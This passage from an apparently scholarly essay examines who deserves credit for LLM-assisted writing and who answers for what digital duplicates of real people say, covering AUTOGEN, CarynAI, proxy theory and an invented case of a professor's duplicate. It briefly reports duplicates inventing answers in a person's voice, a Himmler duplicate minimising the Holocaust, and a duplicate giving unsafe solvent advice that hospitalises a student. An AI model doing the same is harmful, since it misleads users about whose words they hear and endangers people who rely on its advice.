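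The philosopher Sven Nyholm, who co-wrote the 2023 paper on the asymmetry, doubts that a person who writes with an LLM deserves credit. Porsdam Mann, Earp and others had trained versions of GPT-3, which they called AUTOGENs, on academics' published papers. In response, Nyholm argued that a really capable AUTOGEN would be more like a co-author than an enhancement of the researcher's own current efforts. If a researcher let scholars of her past work write a new paper, edited it slightly and put her name on it, those scholars would deserve most of the credit.

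The team replied in *AUTOGEN and the Ethics of Co-Creation with Personalized LLMs* that laboratory heads already put their names on papers that junior colleagues draft, and that Renaissance masters took the credit for pictures that their assistants helped to paint. An AUTOGEN also can't benefit from credit, so leaving its name off isn't unfair to it. Robin could therefore take all the credit without cheating the LLM, but might still not have earned it.

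The comparison with the pianist fails because she is using her skill now and can change how she plays if the piano is out of tune, whereas a personalised LLM predicts what its user would have written. Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, writes that a system's data may show that a painter used to like blue, but not why the painter now has reason to use it in this particular work. Robin's past effort does explain some of the post's merits, such as its style and some of its ideas, but Robin could already claim credit for those ideas when they first appeared. To deserve credit for what is new, Robin has to have judged that it was worth saying, and skimming hardly counts as judging. Even the share due to past effort is hard to estimate, since if a model had few of Robin's posts to learn from, most of its output would come from its general training.

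In *Personalizing AI art boosts credit, not beauty*, Khan, Mikalonytė and colleagues (2026) showed 774 British participants identical paintings with different stories about how the artist had made them. Participants gave artists more credit for using an AI system personalised to the artist than for using a standard one, but they didn't like the paintings any better and were no more willing to call them "true art".

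### Credit in proportion to co-creation

The AUTOGEN team recommends that people create text together with LLMs and receive credit "in proportion to the quality and degree of co-creation involved". The user should put thought into the prompts, develop and edit the drafts, and check the facts. This applies to both standard and personalised LLMs. The team makes an exception for academics who cannot write because of illness or disability, who should be able to claim credit even if the model does most of the work. The team justifies this exception on grounds of fairness and inclusion, so it is better understood as a policy about access to academic careers than as a claim about what anyone has achieved.

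Participants in the four-country experiment did not apply this standard. Robin skimmed the post in every version of the story, so under the co-creation proposal Robin deserves little credit for using either LLM. But participants in three of the countries gave Robin considerably more credit for using the personalised one.

*AUTOGEN and the Ethics of Co-Creation with Personalized LLMs* also says that someone who reviews a text and approves it without changes has taken responsibility for it. That rule is sensible for blame, but approving a text deserves much less credit than improving it, and may deserve very little if the review was superficial. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) includes a warning that there is "a huge cognitive difference" between nodding along to a text and doing productive thinking. People may also become good at checking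 texts through practice in writing them. Porsdam Mann, Earp and two colleagues raise the worry that relying on AI drafts erodes this ability, citing a paper that Voinea was still preparing with co-authors in 2025.

Readers can't judge a user's contribution unless they know what it was. Porsdam Mann and colleagues want academics who submit an article to state how they used an LLM and attach their prompts and the text it produced. They did this themselves because they had used ChatGPT for a brainstorming document.

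### Does the text have an author?

Some philosophers would say that Marta's articles had no author until she published them. Van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker (2024) argue in *Authorship and ChatGPT* that an author must know that they are writing, know what they are writing about, and use their own words. ChatGPT doesn't meet these conditions, so its texts start out without an author, but they can acquire one. The paper's example is a snail whose trail on a beach happens to spell "I love you". The trail becomes a declaration of love only when the reader's partner writes "Really! —Elizabeth" underneath and so makes the words her own.

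This explains well why Marta is to blame, since she made the accusation her own when she published it. It explains credit less well, because Elizabeth deserves credit for the affectionate gesture but none for the snail's handwriting. Van Woudenberg and colleagues treat praise and punishment together, as things an author may deserve for a text. The snail example is a reason to separate them, because signing a text makes someone answerable for it without earning them praise for composing it.

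Moruzzi (2026) argues in *AI and the Responsibility-Bearing Status of Authorship* that being an author takes more than signing a work. On this reading of copyright law, an author can answer for a work because they intended to make a work of that kind, guided how it took shape, and expressed a point of view that others can question. Each of these is a matter of degree. American courts recognised a man as the author of a map because he had directed the printer in specific detail, but refused to recognise a promoter who gave an animator a general brief and kept the right to approve the result. Marta's one-line prompts look more like the promoter's brief, so she may not be the author of either article. She is still to blame for spreading a false accusation, because that is wrong regardless of who wrote it.

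Cao also bases authorship on answerability, and asks whether a person's reasons shaped the work as it developed. Generating twenty versions and choosing one may not be enough for authorship. Cao worries that the asymmetry leaves users "losing on both sides", because they take full responsibility but share the credit with the system. On the 2023 argument, though, Marta shares credit with no one. Nobody earned the credit she lacks, and she could have earned some by doing more of the work.

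Credit is easier to earn under the norms of scientific authorship. In *Authorship Without Writing*, Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) compare two professors. Smith gives a junior researcher a thesis, a rough structure and some references, criticises the draft and approves the final version. Jones does the same with an LLM. Smith meets the four criteria that medical journal editors use: contributing to the conception or analysis, drafting or critically revising, approving the final version, and being accountable for it. Jones must therefore meet them too, and denying Jones authorship would mean denying it to many senior scientists.

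The comparison is convincing about authorship, but it reveals a problem with credit. Smith shares the byline with the junior researcher, while Jones, who did no more than Smith, is listed as the sole author. Hurshman and colleagues see this as a pragmatic reason to list the LLM as an author. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, rules this out because AI tools can't take responsibility for a paper. Practical Ethics (2024) interprets taking responsibility as being able to assert and stand behind the paper's conclusions. In very large medical studies, no one person can do that for every part, but each part should at least have someone who can.

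### When the LLM has the main idea

Marta did almost nothing, but a user can also do demanding work on an idea that came entirely from an LLM. Suppose three computer scientists ask an LLM for a faster way to find a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. The LLM produces a new algorithm and a proof that it works. The three spend weeks checking, simplifying and clarifying the proof, then publish a paper stating that the main ideas came from the LLM.

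On the co-creation proposal, they deserve credit for that work and little for the main ideas. Their work is much harder than skimming a blog post, since few people could check such a proof. They fit the comparison with Professor Jones less well, because Jones supplied the thesis. But under the medical editors' criteria, analysis can take the place of conception, and simplifying a proof is a kind of critical revision. The three can therefore reasonably claim authorship of the paper, even though they did not discover the algorithm. Moruzzi explains that patent law makes a similar distinction: an inventor must form a "definite and permanent" idea of the invention, which is different from expressing it well.

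It is harder to say who deserves credit for the discovery. The AI company's staff deserve credit for building the model, but building it isn't the same as solving this problem. Voinea and her co-authors deny that an AI system can be morally responsible, though they allow in their 2021 paper that one might display the intellectual virtues that come from study. By extension, mathematicians could admire the model's reasoning without thinking the model deserves a reward. If so, the discovery creates an achievement gap of the kind Porsdam Mann and colleagues predicted.

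There is no such gap for blame. If the proof contains an error that careful checking would have caught, the three authors are at fault for publishing it. Credit might also belong to someone they have never heard of, because text from an LLM may echo sources that its user has never read, as Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Provenance Problem*. If the central idea turned out to come from an obscure earlier paper, the three would owe its author a citation, but they would be to blame for omitting it only if a reasonable search would have found the paper.

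## Who answers for what a digital duplicate says?

In the four-country experiment, Robin at least skimmed the personalised LLM's post before publishing it. A digital duplicate, an AI system built to imitate a real person, talks to other people directly, and that person may never see the conversation. The influencer Caryn Marjorie, who was getting nearly 300,000 messages a day from fans, authorised a duplicate called CarynAI that charged them up to $1 a minute. One user spent thousands of dollars on it and said it had helped him manage post-traumatic stress disorder, although nobody had designed it for therapy. Kozlovski (2025) asks in *Deepfakes and Beyond* whether Marjorie is responsible for what CarynAI says.

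### Making and naming a duplicate

A duplicate is usually a personalised LLM, trained on the person's messages, essays or transcripts. The developer may also connect it to a store of the person's documents, which the software searches for each question. Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, describe what happens when neither the training data nor the documents contain the answer. If someone asks a duplicate of the philosopher Derek Parfit where he most liked to take photographs, and the data don't show this, the system will either reply that the answer isn't available or make a plausible guess from its general training. The user can't tell such a guess from something Parfit wrote. *Beloved Afterlives* (2026), which compares several duplicates of dead people, therefore favours recording that the person left no answer.

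Many companies and researchers call these systems "digital twins". The term comes from engineering, where it means a computer model that tracks a real machine through a constant stream of data. In a 2025 paper, *Digital twins or AI SIMs?*, Voinea, Porsdam Mann and Earp proposed "AI SIM" instead, short for AI simulation of an individual mind. Annoni and colleagues report that Voinea and her co-authors object to "twin" because a twin is a closely related but distinct individual, whereas these systems are meant to simulate a specific person's psychology. The name can affect whose words people think they are hearing. People don't attribute one twin's promise to the other, but "simulation" ties the words to the original while signalling that the original didn't say them.

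Annoni and colleagues also reject "twin", but for the opposite reason. They think it exaggerates the resemblance, and that "AI SIM" risks doing the same. On the weakest reading of "twin", the system's replies must be similar enough to pass for the person's own. A stricter reading requires the system to draw on the person's memories and values and to act consistently across work, friendship and family life. The strictest requires the system to have experiences like the person's. Annoni and colleagues argue that current systems don't meet even the weakest standard. Their main evidence is an experiment with a model trained on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writings, in which experts and blog readers could largely tell its answers from his.

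That is weak evidence about systems that keep improving. Zohny (2025), in *The Specter of Corporate Necromancy*, cites a study that simulated 1,052 people from two-hour interviews. The simulations matched people's questionnaire answers about as consistently as the people matched their own earlier answers. Jurčys, Fenwick and Minssen, in *From AI SIM to AI Twinning*, suggest a spectrum from imitation through simulation and emulation to replication, which allows for such progress. But even a perfect prediction isn't an endorsement. A woman may know that her husband will accept a job offer, but he hasn't accepted it until he says so himself.

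### What a duplicate can stand in for

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argue that duplicates could make people less scarce, since a duplicate can work while the original is busy. Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Duplicates, Relational Scarcity, and Value*, responded with the idea of relational scarcity, the limits on how many relationships a person can maintain and how deep they can be. A duplicate can give more people advice or entertainment in someone's style, but it can't share an experience with them. Someone who sends a duplicate to chat with their friend Eve isn't spending time with Eve, and may not even know what the duplicate is telling her. Nyholm (2024) replied to the commentary in *Digital Duplicates and Personal Scarcity*, but the exchange is about the value of people and relationships rather than blame.

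Still, the example of Eve implies that people are more to blame for what a duplicate says if they know about it, because they can't correct what they don't know about. Voinea and her co-authors don't draw this conclusion. In a footnote, they imagine a duplicate that keeps a lonely grandparent company between video calls and sends the grandchild a summary of each day's conversation. The summaries would keep the grandchild involved, but they would also make the grandchild more responsible, because a grandchild who reads that the duplicate has been recommending a dubious investment can no longer plead ignorance.

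A duplicate might also finish something its original started. Voinea and colleagues mention a parent who dies before completing a long letter of advice for a child's 18th birthday. In *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension* (2025), Iglesias, Earp, Voinea and their co-authors argue that duplicates may achieve some of the aims for which people want to live longer, even if they don't literally extend anyone's life. Finishing a novel is one such aim. If the novelist's notes settle the ending, the novelist deserves credit for it, whoever or whatever writes the last chapters. But if the duplicate invents a scene that defames a real neighbour, the novelist never had the chance to cut it. The people who published the book are to blame, just as Marta was for the café article.

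### The people involved, and whether they agreed

Responsibility for a duplicate's words may fall on the duplicated person, the maker who gathers the data and sets up the duplicate, the AI company that runs the underlying model, or the user. One person can have two of these roles.

Marjorie agreed to be duplicated, and CarynAI was meant to make money from her fans. She didn't write its replies, but she controlled whether it was offered to them, and she could have foreseen that some would be lonely or unwell. On the principles set out earlier, she shares the blame for harms of that kind if she did nothing to reduce the risk.

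A person who never agreed to be duplicated is in a very different position. Kozlovski describes a hypothetical case from the philosopher Paula Sweeney in which John makes a duplicate of his former partner, Abigail, so that he can carry on the relationship. Abigail doesn't control the duplicate and has no reason to expect it, so nothing it says is her fault. John both made the duplicate and uses it, and he wrongs her even if it never says anything false. Porsdam Mann told ScienceNews that makers should always get consent, but that no law stopped them from making a duplicate without it.

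After people die, they can't correct their duplicate or withdraw consent they gave while alive. Zohny warns that a company hosting a dead person's duplicate could make it advertise to the family or support causes the person opposed. The dead can still be to blame for decisions they made while alive, such as authorising a duplicate they knew was unreliable, but not for changes a company makes later. When Kozlovski asked a duplicate of Heinrich Himmler about the Holocaust, it replied that "we have worked hard to put [it] behind us". The people who made and released the duplicate are to blame for that reply, not Himmler.

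*Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* (2025) notes that people may hold a museum curator accountable for harm done by the digital duplicate of a Holocaust survivor, even though the curator can't fully control what it says. Whether this is fair depends on what testing and supervision a careful museum would have done.

Danaher and Nyholm propose conditions that together make it permissible to create and use a digital duplicate. The duplicated person must give informed consent to the duplicate's creation and continued use. The duplicate must do some good, people must know that they are talking to a duplicate, and someone must take appropriate steps to reduce the risks. The duplicate must also not replace the real person where their presence is morally required, as when a spouse wants to talk about their day. These conditions don't settle who is to blame for a particular reply, because someone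 can be right to use a duplicate and still be to blame for using it carelessly.

Voinea, Nyholm, Sweeney, Kozlovski and Constantinescu are among the 23 co-authors who propose a broader framework in *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2026). The paper grew out of a meeting of experts in Singapore in September 2025, according to its preprint, *Beyond Deepfakes* (2025). The framework has two tiers. Harm and proportionality are its basis, and the values of information permission, transparency, authenticity and appropriate access support them. The weight of each consideration varies between fields such as medicine, education, memorials and entertainment, because the co-authors regard duplicates as tools for specific contexts rather than general-purpose technology.

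The four values can help identify who is at fault, although accountability isn't one of them. For example, a maker who lets users believe they are talking to the real person violates transparency. If a user then relies on bad advice because it seemed to come from that person, the maker is partly to blame for the result, even if the maker didn't know the advice was wrong.

### When a proxy's acts count as one's own

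Sweeney (2023), in *Avatars as Proxies*, argues that people who send an avatar to act for them take on responsibility for what it does. She adapts the philosopher Luciano Floridi's account of proxies, in which a full proxy both represents someone and can act in their place. A photograph isn't a full proxy because it can't act for the person it represents, and neither is someone who keeps your place in a queue, because they act for you without representing you.

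In her main example, Bill sends John to vote for him at a council meeting. John's vote counts as Bill's, and Bill is responsible for its consequences. Bill isn't responsible if John also starts a fight, because the arrangement covered only the vote. But suppose Bill's preferred candidate withdraws, or turns out to be a fraud just before the vote. John then has to guess what Bill would want, and Bill has to answer for the guess. Sweeney calls this the epistemic gap.

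She thinks the gap is more dangerous when the proxy is an AI avatar. A human proxy can weigh conflicting evidence about a person's wishes, but an avatar has to rely on decision software that may be unreliable. Detailed instructions can't anticipate every situation. An avatar that did nothing whenever it was unsure would be nearly useless, and doing nothing can also cause harm.

Sweeney is right that the council must count John's vote as Bill's, but this doesn't show that Bill deserves blame for it. If John deliberately votes for a candidate Bill despises, the vote still counts, but nobody who knew the facts would resent Bill for it unless he should have known that John was unreliable. Sweeney also points out that the law holds employers liable for what their employees do. But a blameless employer can be liable, so liability doesn't show that the employer is morally to blame.

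Her prediction that people will blame the represented person anyway is more convincing. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) gives several reasons why they might. Recipients may not know whether a message came from the person, the duplicate, or someone using the duplicate for help. A duplicate may also stay within a broad permission while saying something the person would never have approved, and its familiar style makes the words look like the person's own. The company, the maker and the user can all blame one another. Sweeney adds that an employer might encourage staff to use avatars so that it always has a named employee to blame when something goes wrong.

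### Can nobody be to blame?

Sweeney worries that the represented person will carry too much responsibility, while Constantinescu argues that sometimes nobody can be held morally responsible for what a generative avatar does. In the abstract on PhilPeople, she calls these situations proxy gaps and attributes them to the way LLMs shape the avatar's representation of a person. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) explains that in such gaps, people don't understand how the system produces its output and have less power to influence it. John could have phoned Bill before voting, but a person may be asleep while their duplicate answers hundreds of people.

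Constantinescu wrote that article without Voinea, and the argument in Voinea's 2026 paper on chatbots suggests that proxy gaps are narrower than they appear. The duplicated person's consent closes part of the gap, because anyone who authorises a duplicate controls that decision and can foresee that an LLM will sometimes make things up. If they let it give medical advice without checks, they are partly to blame if the advice harms a patient, even though they never saw it. But consent doesn't make them responsible for harms they had no reason to expect, and it counts for less if the company hid the risks from them.

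The company's continuing control over the duplicate closes more of the responsibility gap, because the duty of care that Voinea and colleagues apply to chatbots also covers a chatbot that imitates a real person. If that person is alive and willing, the company can also ask them to check a sample of replies, which it can't do for an invented character.

A duplicate that everyone set up and supervised with care can still give a harmful reply that nobody had reason to expect. Neither consent nor company control settles who answers for that reply, and Constantinescu is right that nobody is to blame for it. The same is true of many accidents, and a company can still owe the victim an apology and compensation. Löhr would add that calling the duplicate a proxy doesn't identify anyone who is answerable to the listener for the false statement. But once someone reports the error, the company can foresee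 more like it and no longer has this excuse.

### A professor's duplicate

Students already consult duplicates of their teachers. *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* (Fenwick and Jurcys, 2025) describes LuFlot, a text-based chatbot built on Floridi's writings that his students can use. Now suppose that Anna Weber, a chemistry professor, licenses a duplicate of herself to her university. The university makes it from her lectures and emails, and an AI company supplies and hosts the model. A student, Noor, asks whether she can heat a certain solvent on an open bench. The duplicate tells her, in Weber's style, that she can. Noor does so, and the fumes put her in hospital. Weber's lectures never mentioned this solvent, so the answer came from the model's general training.

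The case is invented. The judgements below apply the control and foreseeability conditions and the duty of care. Voinea and her co-authors have not published these judgements.

| Version of the case | Weber's blame | The university's blame | The AI company's blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weber agreed after asking sensible questions about testing. She can suspend the duplicate. Nobody knows of earlier errors. | Little or none | Substantial if it didn't test safety questions | Some if it left out reasonable safeguards |
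| Weber knew of similar errors and could have suspended the duplicate, but told nobody. | Substantial | Same as in the first version | Same as in the first version |
| Weber knew of similar errors and reported them to both organisations. She couldn't suspend the duplicate, and they did nothing. | Little or none | Substantial | Substantial |
| Weber never agreed and didn't know that the duplicate existed. | None | Substantial, and it also wronged Weber | Some if it ignored signs that she hadn't agreed |
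| The company's records showed similar errors, but it told nobody. Weber and the university had taken reasonable care. | Little or none | Little or none | Substantial |

Here too, one party can become more blameworthy without making another less so. When Weber knows about the errors and keeps quiet, she is more to blame, but the university is just as much at fault for failing to test the duplicate.

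The university has a weak excuse even if nobody knew of earlier errors. It gave a chemistry duplicate to chemistry students, so it could foresee questions about laboratory safety. It could have blocked those questions or referred them to staff. The AI company may not have known that this duplicate would advise people working with chemicals, but it did know that its model gives confident answers to questions the personal data don't cover.

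Weber's power to suspend the duplicate matters most once she knows about the errors. Without that power, she should still report them and warn her students. She may also be to blame for signing a contract that left her unable to stop a system using her name, unless the university pressured her into it. Even suspending the duplicate might not be enough. Zohny points out that someone could question a duplicate at length and train a new model on its answers, and Weber couldn't switch off that copy.

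Noor's share of the responsibility depends on what she had reason to believe. If the university presented the duplicate as a reliable source of Weber's advice, she had a good excuse for trusting it. Her excuse is weaker if the university clearly told her never to use the duplicate for safety questions. But the university can't rely on a warning buried in its terms of use, especially after giving the duplicate Weber's name and manner to make students trust it.

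Sweeney's account might give a different result when Weber has agreed and taken reasonable care. If the duplicate is Weber's full proxy and safety advice is part of its role, Weber is responsible for the answer, however careful she was. If she licensed it only to explain her lectures, the advice may fall outside the arrangement, like John's fight. Under the control and foreseeability conditions, that limit protects Weber only if she had reason to think the university would enforce it. Even if Weber is not to blame, she may owe Noor a visit and an explanation, as the lorry driver owes the child's family.

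If Weber had died a year before Noor asked the question, Weber could not have learned of errors or suspended the duplicate. She would be to blame only for what she did while alive, such as authorising the duplicate despite knowing that it invented safety advice. The university and the company would have to do the checking she could have helped with. If they couldn't do it properly without her, they should have stopped the duplicate from answering safety questions or withdrawn it.
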